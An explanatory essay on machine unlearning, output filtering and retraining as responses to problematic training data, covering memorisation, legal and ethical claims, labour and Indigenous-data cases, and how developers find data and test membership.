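# What Unlearning, Filtering and Other Repairs After Training Can and Cannot Do About Problematic Training Data

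## How training data shape a model, and what can be changed afterwards

A generative AI model is a program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce text, images or other material. Developers gather most of those examples from the web, and some of the material they gather is problematic, such as a book used without its author's permission, a patient's record, an illegal image, or labels that workers wrote under abusive conditions. Developers often learn of the problem only after the model is finished. Post-training remediation is anything they then do to the model, or to the product around it, to deal with the problem. Its best-known form is machine unlearning, which aims to change a model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the chosen data. How much any such measure can achieve depends on where the data have ended up by then.

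### The path of one document

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page with the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". A crawler copies the page to the developer's servers. At this stage Susan's number is still text in a file, so anyone with access can find it and delete it, along with any backups. The developer decides which pages to keep, where to store them and for how long. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists these decisions among the many points where someone can still intervene.

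Training usually has two stages. Pre-training uses a huge, largely web-scraped dataset to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on smaller, more carefully chosen data, for instance to teach the model the format of a dialogue. The result is a file of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Deleting the original dataset after training would not change how the model runs.

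When a model is deployed, its weights are part of a larger system that includes filters on prompts and answers, access rules and usage limits. Users see only the answers. If an answer contains Susan's number, a user can save it or post it online, where the next crawler may find it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which another company can fine-tune and release, and a third can fine-tune that version. The published weights do not include the first developer's filters. Models also influence later models through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher that can recite its training data exposes the student to those data.

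Studies disagree on how much memorised data passes from a teacher model to its student during distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that a comparison model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them, about 0.9%. Earlier work on machine translation found that students typically do inherit what their teachers memorised. Even in the 2026 experiments, the student acquired the teacher's general ability, and presumably with it some of whatever the questionable data had contributed.

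### What a training step does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after "Susan's phone number is" the model gives "555" a probability of one in ten thousand. The training program turns this into a measure of error, the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

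new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that the developer sets, and the slope is an average over a batch of many documents. So Susan's page changes a vast number of weights very slightly, and its effect is mixed with the effects of everything else in the batch rather than stored in a separate place.

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes training as incremental because the update from one data point influences what later points contribute. Every step after Susan's page therefore depends very slightly on it. Even if someone had recorded the update from her page and now subtracted it, its effects on later updates would remain. Chance also affects the final weights, which depend on the order of the examples, and two training runs on the same data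 can give noticeably different models.

### Memorising and generalising

The training objective rewards the model for producing text like its examples, but developers want it to generalise, that is, to learn patterns that also hold for material it has never seen. A model has memorised particular training material when it retains that material closely enough that someone can reproduce it from the model. The word has a technical meaning here. Cooper and colleagues note that, unlike an actor who sets out to learn a script, the training process treats the examples that end up memorised no differently from the rest.

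One way to tell the two apart is to imagine training without the item in question. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a score that the researcher Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020:

memorisation of x = P(right answer on x, after training with x) − P(right answer on x, after training without x)

"Right" here means matching the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. Their example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on it may well answer "chair", but a model that was not trained on it never would, so the score is high. Susan's digits would also score high if they appear on only one page, since no other text reveals them. A statement that Paris is the capital of France would score close to zero, because thousands of other pages contain the same fact.

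An output alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised a training item. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training item that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later prints the 31 digits may have stored them or may have done the arithmetic. They instead measure memorisation as the number of bits saved by encoding the item with the help of the trained model rather than a reference model that captures only the general patterns. By this measure, GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the data exceed that capacity, the models memorise less about individual items and generalise more.

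Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from much smaller models, so applying it here is an extrapolation. Such a model cannot hold a compressed copy of its whole dataset, and it retains almost none of the average page word for word.

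Models memorise mislabelled and unusual items far more than the average item. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that language models memorise some content even after developers have removed duplicates on a massive scale. Some of this memorisation is useful, since retaining rare examples can help a model deal with rare cases. But a person's phone number is also a rare example, so a model may retain it too.

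### Why deleting the record is not enough

UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, lets participants withdraw. Researchers using the data then get an email telling them to stop using those participants' records. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), which was prompted by one such email, is about what should happen to models already trained on such records. Deleting a record from the dataset is easy, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the data.

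Deleting a record from the training data keeps it out of future models but doesn't remove its influence on existing ones, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi observe in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020). They add in a footnote that the record may still affect future models if developers use the old models as inputs to the new ones. Cao and Yang give an everyday example in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). A member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

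Nobody can delete training data from a large model's weights the way a laptop owner can delete an entry from his search history, because the weights contain no such entries. When specialists talk about removing data from a model, they usually mean training a new model on a dataset without those data.

### Where the idea of unlearning came from

For simpler models, researchers found a way around this early on. Around 2000, *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, dealt with support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on only some of the training examples. The paper showed how to add examples one at a time while keeping the solution exact, and how to reverse the procedure to remove them. This "decremental unlearning" was meant to check, with little computation, how a classifier would do on an example it had not seen, rather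 than to protect privacy.

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" with privacy and security in mind. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on a small number of sums over the data. They could then remove an item's influence by subtracting its term from each sum and recomputing the model. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Neel and colleagues point out that such methods suit only very structured problems.

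The demand for unlearning came from law. The European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and by October 2014 Google had taken down 171,183 links. The EU then passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. It took effect in 2018, and Article 17 gave people a right to have personal data about them erased. It is still disputed whether that right covers trained models, but many computer scientists assumed that it did and looked for methods that took less computation than retraining. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024. Only 20 dated from before 2016, and more than half appeared in 2024, when the research was mostly about generative AI.

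### The retrained baseline

The standard of success in this literature is a comparison with a model that never had the data. The forget set is the data that the model should unlearn. The retain set is the data whose effects it should keep, in the standard definition everything else in the training data. The retrained baseline is a model that the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, the comparison runs between probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it yields models with the same distribution as retraining would. A common relaxation, borrowed from research on privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

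P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the match is exact, and larger values allow a looser one.

By this standard, a correct answer on the forget set is not evidence that unlearning has failed. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a dataset of circles, stars and other shapes, with two circles and one star in the forget set. A model retrained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data. It misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. For typical items, a perfect repair may therefore have no observable effect.

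In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) address the objections that retraining a frontier model costs too much to serve as a reference, and that the retrained model may still give the unwanted answer because of duplicates or other sources. They reply that the retrained baseline defines what it means to remove the influence of data and was never meant to guarantee that the model would withhold the answer. That seems right. An author who objects that a company used a book without permission therefore has reason to care about the baseline, though it may not matter to Susan, who wants nobody to get her number from a chatbot.

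Suppose Susan's number appeared on five pages and the developer found only three. A model retrained without those three can still learn the number from the other two. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing the three known pages "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing everything that the pages exemplify. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Because these definitions conflict, a developer's statement that a model has "unlearned" something means little until the developer names the baseline.

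### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes a model or product less likely to output chosen material, whatever its weights contain. Achieving one does not achieve the other, though people often assume it does.

Suppression leaves what the model learned in its weights. A filter that catches Susan's number doesn't change the model, and the operator may have to keep the number on file so that the filter can recognise it. Suppression falls further short of removal when the data taught the model a skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without authorisation, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer then makes the model refuse every question in that dataset. The data would appear to be gone in a test that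 asked only those questions. But the model may still be better at mathematics than it would have been without the data, in which case the developer keeps the benefit of the unauthorised training.

A model can still produce material that its developer left out of the training data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted for one, because the licensed pictures include people's own snapshots, for example from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues also say that a model could generate a phone number after every page containing it was removed. This is true in principle, though the model is unlikely to hit the right digits by chance. In their more worrying medical example, a model that has learned from many patients similar to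 a person called Susan, and that gets a few public facts about her in the prompt, may infer her state of health even if the training data contain no record of hers.

The repairs open to a developer differ in which of these goals they serve:

- An output filter is software that checks each answer and blocks or alters it before the user sees it.
- Refusal training is extra training that makes the model decline certain requests or answer "I don't know".
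- Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to bring the model closer to the retrained baseline, with nothing to guarantee that the two match.
- Retraining discards the weights and trains a new model on the retain set.
- Deleting the model destroys the weights altogether, sometimes because a regulator or court has ordered it.

Filters and refusals suppress what a model learned from problematic data but leave it in the weights. Retraining and deletion remove it, but only from weights the developer still controls. They don't change copies on other people's servers or student models already trained on the old model's answers. Approximate unlearning is meant to remove what the model learned, but it often only suppresses it.

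## Deciding what the wrong is and where it lies

A developer who finds a stolen medical record in the training data could filter the model's answers, adjust its weights, retrain it or pay the patient. Which of these would help depends on what the wrong is, and the wrong can lie in four places.

The model may output something harmful, as when a chatbot recites someone's private record to a stranger. The weights may contain something that nobody should have, even if no user has extracted it yet. This matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because the developer's filters don't come with them. The developer may have obtained the data wrongly, by piracy, by breaking a promise or by exploiting the people who made them. The developer may also have gained from the data while the people who supplied them got little or nothing. A pirated novel that a chatbot recites word for word involves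 all four problems, and an output filter addresses only the first.

### The replacement test

Suppose that the developer replaced the model today, at no cost, with the retrained baseline, a model never trained on the data, and that no copy of the old weights survived. What would the developer still owe, and to whom?

If a developer could replace its model today with one never trained on the problematic data and then owe nobody anything, the wrong lay entirely in the outputs or the weights, and a good enough technical repair can in principle put it right. For example, if a medical chatbot learned an outdated dosage from a licensed textbook and the developer replaces the model before anyone acts on the advice, nobody has a claim left. But if the developer would still owe something after the replacement, no change to the weights can meet that obligation, however good unlearning methods become.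 Replacing the model changes future outputs, but it doesn't undo the copying, past working conditions, any disclosures or the money earned in the meantime.

| Case | What the replacement would end | What the developer would still owe, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked medical record | The risk that the model reveals the record | To the patient: notice of what happened, deletion of the other copies, and redress for the collection and for any disclosure so far |
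| A pirated book | Recitation of the book, and whatever skill the model drew from it | To the author and publisher: payment for the unauthorised copy, and perhaps a share of what the developer saved or earned |
| Recordings of an Indigenous language, used without the community's consent | The model's ability in the language, so far as it came from these recordings | To the community: return or deletion of the recordings, a say over future uses and a share of the benefits |
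| Labels made by underpaid or traumatised workers | Whatever the model learned from the labels, which may be harmless and useful | To the workers: back pay, medical care and compensation for injury |

The right-hand column lists moral claims, and whether a court would enforce them varies by country and by case. The test doesn't show how large a claim is, so it can't put a price on one book among millions. It also can't establish that the developer did wrong. The entry for the book holds only if copying it without permission was wrongful, which many lawyers would dispute for some kinds of copying.

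The replacement helps the injured party at least somewhat in the first three rows, but it does nothing for the workers in the last row because their complaint was not about the model.

### Why collecting data can itself violate privacy

The patient in the first row may still object after the swap, even if no user ever saw the record and the secret is no longer at risk. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why.

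Nissenbaum holds that privacy means information flowing appropriately, and that what is appropriate depends on the social setting. A description of a flow has to specify who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, to get treatment. If the record ends up on an AI developer's server, both the recipient and the terms have changed. This breach happens when the record arrives there, before training begins. If a chatbot later recites the record, that is a second breach with a new recipient. Perfect unlearning would prevent the second breach but could not undo the first.

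The theory also explains why "it was on the public web" is an incomplete defence. Someone who describes an illness on a support forum is writing for fellow patients. A crawler that copies the post into a training set passes it on under terms the writer probably never considered.

However, contextual integrity doesn't rule out every new use of data, because Nissenbaum allows a new practice to displace an old norm if the practice serves the purposes of the setting better. A hospital might be able to justify training a diagnostic model on its own patients' records this way, but a developer who scraped a leaked file to train a general chatbot would struggle to do so. The theory gives no clear answer for much ordinary web text, because people have conflicting expectations about how their posts may be used.

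Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, reach a similar conclusion by analogy. They imagine a state that collects detailed information about its citizens' whereabouts and convincingly promises never to use or share it. The citizens can still object that the state shouldn't have the information. Similarly, a person may object to a model that encodes private facts about them even if its filters never fail. Truly removing those facts would answer the part of this objection that is about holding the information, but not the complaint about the original collection that contextual integrity adds.

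### A labour case: data workers in Kenya

In late 2021 OpenAI was building a tool to detect text about violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. It needed labelled examples, so it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

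About three dozen people did the labelling, taking home between $1.32 and $2 an hour depending on seniority and performance. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Of four workers who described the job, three said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four described being mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene of abuse that he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful.

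Sama disputed several of these points. It put the quota at 70 passages a shift and pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and said licensed therapists were available at any time. It added that the $12.50 also covered overheads and other staff. OpenAI replied that pay and mental health care were Sama's responsibility. Even on Sama's figures, the lowest-paid workers earned slightly less than the $1.52 minimum that Perrigo cites for a receptionist in Nairobi.

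OpenAI built the resulting detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before users saw it. If OpenAI now replaced it with a detector trained without the Kenyan labels, users would lose some protection until other people had read and labelled similar passages, and the original workers would be no better off. Ending the work didn't compensate them either. When Sama cancelled its OpenAI contracts in February 2022, most of the team moved to other work that didn't include the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

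The lawsuits that followed in Kenya concern other Sama workers, who moderated Facebook posts for Meta rather than labelling training data. The cases are evidence about the same contractor and a similar injury. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, has traced their course. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and poor mental health support. In March 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation centre, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. Mediation failed, and in September 2024 an appeal court allowed both cases to proceed.

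WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* reports that more than 140 workers were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that 35 tech workers have petitioned against a bill that they describe as an attempt to protect Meta and Sama from such suits.

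By then Sama had given up moderation for Meta and was labelling AI data for it instead. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract, WHIO reported. By November it was winding down and liquidating its assets, and it blamed the lawsuits, according to TIME (2026). That month the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for the affected data workers and an investigation of the companies. It objects that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026). The replacement test concerns what is still owed and to whom. For these workers, who has to pay matters just as much, because a claim against a company in liquidation may be worth very little.

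### A community case: recordings of te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud, and collected about 300 hours of speech within ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori people.

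In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The Whisper paper lists 1,381 of those hours as Māori. The true figure may be lower, since the paper reports that software mislabelled a lot of English audio as Welsh. Members of Te Hiku responded in early 2023 with an essay titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where the audio came from, and who gave OpenAI the right to build something from it and release the result.

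A version of Whisper trained without any Māori would not answer those questions. Some speakers might even object to it, because they could find a tool that handles Māori useful. Te Hiku objected to outsiders making the decision. The same concern appears in the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, including data about their languages.

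This kind of claim fits poorly with a right to erasure that belongs to individuals. A speaker who consents to the use of a recording does not consent for everyone else who speaks the language, and withdrawing that consent removes only that speaker's voice. The claim also leaves open who may speak for the community when its members disagree. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so other people would still have copies even if it withdrew the model.

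Te Hiku carried on with its own software, which by 2024 could transcribe te reo with 92% accuracy, according to the chip company Nvidia. So it was possible to have technology for the language without handing over the recordings.

### Whether clean outputs are enough

Many engineers who work on filters and unlearning assume, usually without saying so, that a model is compliant if its outputs are clean. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, call this assumption output equivalence. It is attractive because the outputs are what reach the public, and a regulator can test them without seeing the training data. It also seems arbitrary to ban one model and allow another that answers every prompt in the same way. The assumption is correct for a wrong that lies only in the outputs, such as the outdated dosage.

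There are two versions of it, though, and Utsunomiya and colleagues move between them. In the looser one, the model simply no longer outputs the offending material. In the stricter one, for every prompt x and every answer y,

P(y given x, repaired model) = P(y given x, retrained model)

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. A filter that blocks every answer containing Susan's phone number meets the looser standard, but it fails the stricter one if a model retrained without the number would answer the same prompts instead of refusing. A model retrained without unlicensed pictures, such as the image generator CommonCanvas, meets the stricter standard by definition but may still output Mickey Mouse. A developer who claims compliance because a model's outputs are clean therefore needs to say which standard the model meets.

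### The completed act and the head start

Utsunomiya and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that unlearning or filtering works perfectly, and they still hold that it cannot cure unlawful copying.

Their main reason is that the copying has already happened. When a developer downloads a pirated collection of books and saves it to a server, they argue, the infringement is complete, and deleting the collection a year later doesn't undo it. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property and may get a lighter punishment but has still committed a theft. They say the same of training, because the computer repeatedly loads copies of the works into memory. A developer may also have broken a licence or a website's terms of use, which can be binding even where copyright law would permit the copying.

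Another strand of the argument is about what the developer gained. It avoided paying to license the data or make its own, and it may also have finished its model sooner. Utsunomiya and colleagues borrow the idea of a "head start" from trade secret law, which lets a court neutralise a lead obtained by improper means. Suppose pirated books let a company launch six months early and sign up a million customers. If the company then makes its model unlearn the books perfectly, the model loses whatever it learned from them, but the company still has the customers and six months of revenue.

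Utsunomiya and colleagues also worry about incentives. If a developer that copies without permission has a one in five chance of being caught and paying $20 million in penalties and cleaning costs, the expected cost of copying is $4 million. A licence might cost $10 million, so a developer that cares only about money would copy. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "delete it if caught" is a weak deterrent. They conclude that remedies may sometimes have to apply to the model itself.

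Some of their arguments fit poorly with the premise of perfect repair. They say, for example, that the weights remain an infringing copy because the right attack could extract the works. But if the repaired model answers every prompt exactly as the retrained one would, an attack through prompts can extract nothing more from it than from the retrained one. Only someone who examined the weights directly might find a trace. Their remark that the benefit of the data stays in the parameters has the same problem. These are good objections to filters and to imperfect unlearning, which is what developers have in practice. Only their arguments about the past copying, the money saved and the lead in the market still hold against perfect unlearning.

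A bigger weakness is that the legal premise is disputed. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that acquiring copyrighted works and training on them without authorisation is infringement, from which it follows almost trivially that later repairs can't change the fact that infringement happened. Several American scholars, however, argue that training extracts patterns from works rather than their expression and so counts as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. EU law allows text and data mining of works that the developer accessed lawfully, unless the rights holder has opted out. Japanese law is more permissive still, though it doesn't allow uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

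Utsunomiya and colleagues acknowledge that the law is unsettled. Defenders of training compare it to Google's scanning of books for a search index, which an American court accepted as fair use. Utsunomiya and colleagues reply that a search index sends readers to the book, while a generative model can produce a substitute for it. They add that a market for licensing training data now exists, so a developer who takes the data for free deprives authors of a fee. But whether a model substitutes for a given work is a factual question, and the answer is probably different for a news article than for a recipe blog.

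It helps to separate acquisition from training, as a US federal judge did in 2025 in ruling that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. On that view, the completed-act argument holds for the pirated book in the table and fails for a book that the developer bought and scanned. Where the argument holds, it settles only whether the developer is liable, not what the remedy should be. A repair can still count in the developer's favour when the remedy is decided, as returning the property does for the thief.

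### Unlearning as a partial tool for compliance

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, take a narrower view of what unlearning is for. They searched the EU's AI Act for duties that unlearning might help a developer meet and found six uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing the effects of data an attacker has planted, curbing other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law.

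On copyright, Marino and colleagues accept the central point of the completed-act argument. They assume that if a developer trains on works whose owners had opted out, unlearning doesn't cure the violation, because it occurred when the developer used the data. Unlearning may still help prevent further violations, in which the model reproduces the works in its answers. They take a similar view of the Act's data governance rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. The dataset itself must meet those rules, and unlearning on the finished model can't make up for a failure to do so. In both cases, they say that lawmakers or courts should clarify the point.

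Utsunomiya and colleagues contrast their work with that of Marino and colleagues, but both groups think that a past violation stays a violation. Marino and colleagues are more interested in duties about what the model will do next, and a repair can be exactly what the law requires for those duties.

The measure of success depends on the duty. Suppose a developer finds that some of the scans used to train a diagnostic model were mislabelled. The law requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the developer should test whether the model has become accurate enough. It doesn't need to show that the weights match the retrained baseline, or that nobody could tell which scans it removed. If the same developer wanted to protect patients against an attack that extracts their records, it should measure how often such attacks succeed instead of accuracy.

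Marino and colleagues leave open whether a developer that corrects an unlawful dataset must also remove the effect of the bad data from models it has already trained. If it must, unlearning could become much more important, because it might be a cheaper way to comply than retraining from scratch. But if regulators accept a cheap repair too readily, the incentive problem returns.

Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, are among the more enthusiastic supporters of unlearning, and they see this danger too. They like that artists could have works removed at any time after training, instead of having a couple of weeks to opt out before the next version. But they warn against letting developers train on anything on the grounds that they can remove it later. They argue that unlearning must not become a way to escape accountability for data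 that nobody should have used at all, such as images of child abuse.

### What people want when they ask a model to forget

Aslam and colleagues ask whether the technical aims of unlearning match the ethical reasons researchers give for it. They distinguish never having known something or forgetting it exactly (retraining), forgetting it imperfectly (approximate unlearning), and knowing it but not acting on it (filters and refusals). People who ask for one of these outcomes often get a different one.

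Their invented example is a man called Dorian, whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts have since disappeared from the web, but a language model now repeats the accusation whenever someone enters his name. Dorian wants the link between his name and the fraud removed permanently. His case is favourable for unlearning because the posts never spread, so a model retrained without them would have no other source for the story. But an approximate method can't guarantee that no trace is left. And if an employer has already turned him down because of the chatbot's answer, then by the replacement test he is owed something that even retraining wouldn't provide.

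The real cases discussed are less about technical limits than about choices. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced public code almost exactly, which raised complaints about licences and attribution. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, responded with a filter for exact matches, but the model kept the patterns it had learned from the code. That may satisfy a programmer who only wanted the copying to stop, but it does nothing for one who objected to the training.

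Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, received complaints about both explicit images and artists' work. For version 2.0, it removed explicit material from the training data and trained from scratch, but its founder confirmed that the artists' works had stayed in. Aslam and colleagues infer that retraining was possible and that the company chose which complaint to address. Their inference is fair for Stable Diffusion, but an image generator of 2022 cost far less to train than the largest language models do. Version 1.5 also stayed in circulation, so even for the complaint about explicit images, the company provided a cleaner new model without withdrawing the old one.

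Aslam and colleagues base their moral argument about these cases on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. You can't demand that a friend completely forget something embarrassing you did, since human memory doesn't work that way. But a developer can retrain a model, at least in principle, and so can't use the same excuse. This is a good reply to developers who dismiss exact removal as an unreachable ideal, but it doesn't show that they must always retrain, because retraining can cost far more than the wrong would justify. Spending millions of dollars on retraining to remove one person's outdated job title would be hard to defend, particularly if that person would have preferred compensation.

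Aslam and colleagues therefore recommend that developers have a duty to state which kind of forgetting they are aiming for and what moral goal it serves. Developers who settle for less than exact removal should also justify that choice publicly. Dorian would then learn whether the company had removed the accusation or merely hidden it.

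## Finding the data and measuring what the model kept

Before a company can remove the false accusation against Dorian from its model, it has to find the posts that accused him. Unless it deletes the whole model, it needs a list of phrases for an output filter to match, a forget set for an unlearning method, or a list of documents to leave out when it retrains.

Retraining from scratch doesn't make up for an incomplete list of text to delete, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. Then they deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these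 had survived in the data as near-copies or in shorter pieces, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers deleted partial matches as well, the share fell to about 1%.

### Searching the stored data

If the developer still has the training data, exact copies are easy to find. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its OLMo language models, along with a search tool described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The tool's index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Susan's phone number is" are therefore next to each other, and the tool can find them the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The tool compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds, and it gives the original address for most web pages. A match shows that the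 words are in the data, but not that the model learned them from that document.

Near-copies are harder to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-step search. First, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document, which is the same for identical documents. It then breaks each document into overlapping runs of tokens and condenses them into a signature, so that documents with many runs in common tend to get similar signatures. This technique, MinHash, avoids comparing every pair of documents. Finally, for pairs with similar signatures, the program counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one document into the other.

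Developers built these searches to shrink their datasets. *K2-V2* (2025) reports discarding about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, which left 40 billion. Its developers then grouped the near-duplicates and kept one document from each group. This can complicate a later removal request, because if Susan asks a developer to remove her page, the surviving copy may come from a website she has never heard of. Beam's developers also accept some false matches, which do little harm when they are thinning out a dataset, but a false match in a forget set means unlearning somebody else's page.

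A model can combine what it learns from several copies of a passage even when the copies differ slightly. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a passage in the training data. Replacing four tokens in the copies barely weakened the signs that the model had memorised the original, although such edits can hide the copies from a search for long identical stretches of text.

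Searching for shared wording misses texts that express the same content in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of OLMo 3 for equivalents of programming problems from two public tests. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found an equivalent for 76% of the problems in one test and for every problem in the other. No standard matching method found more than 6.5% of these equivalents. The embedding search took eight high-end processors two days, even though it covered only 1% of the pre-training data plus the smaller datasets used afterwards.

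An embedding search can also find translations if the embedding model handles both languages. The trained model's answers are a poor guide to whether a translation was in the data. *OWL* (2025) translated passages from English books into six languages in which the books had never appeared. GPT-4o still named the book and author 69.4% of the time, so it must have learned about the books in other languages.

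No search can settle whether quotations belong on the list. Dorian would want every page that repeats the accusation removed, but a novelist who objects to a pirated copy may not mind a review that quotes two lines.

### Records and later models

A search can show that a novel is in the data, but not whether the developer bought it or downloaded it from a pirate site. Finding that out requires provenance records, which show where the data came from, what terms it came under, and which models used it.

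It is easy to overlook that a model may have trained on only part of a public dataset. For example, one model with 7 billion parameters trained on an undisclosed part of DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages. Anyone can look up a page in the collection, but outsiders can't tell whether this model trained on it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore couldn't use the collection as a source of texts that the model was known to have seen.

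Several models may also share a dataset. Different developers trained OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 on DCLM-Baseline, so a private page in that dataset is a problem for both models. Private data is harder to trace through distillation. A search of a student model's training data for Susan's page would find nothing, even if some of the teacher's answers contained her number. Only a record of which model wrote the answers would lead an investigator back to the page. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer depends on other companies to keep and disclose such records.

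### Membership inference

Susan can't search the company's data herself. She can ask the chatbot for her number, but what a model knows about a subject is weak evidence that it trained on a particular text. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do so from Wikipedia, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

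Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the examples a model sees. The most thorough version works like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models similar to the one under suspicion, some with the item and some without it.
2. The tester measures each reference model's loss on the item, which shows what losses are typical with and without training on it.
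3. The tester measures the suspect model's loss on the item and works out which group it resembles more.
4. If the resemblance to the first group passes a chosen cut-off, the tester concludes that the item was in the data.

Some tests need less compute because they compare the item with other texts instead of using reference models. One of them adjusts the model's loss for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

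A lower cut-off catches more training items but produces more false positives. Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts that were in the data and 5% of those that weren't. If an investigator tries it on 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the data, it will flag 20 of those 100 and 495 of the others, so most of the flagged texts will be false positives.

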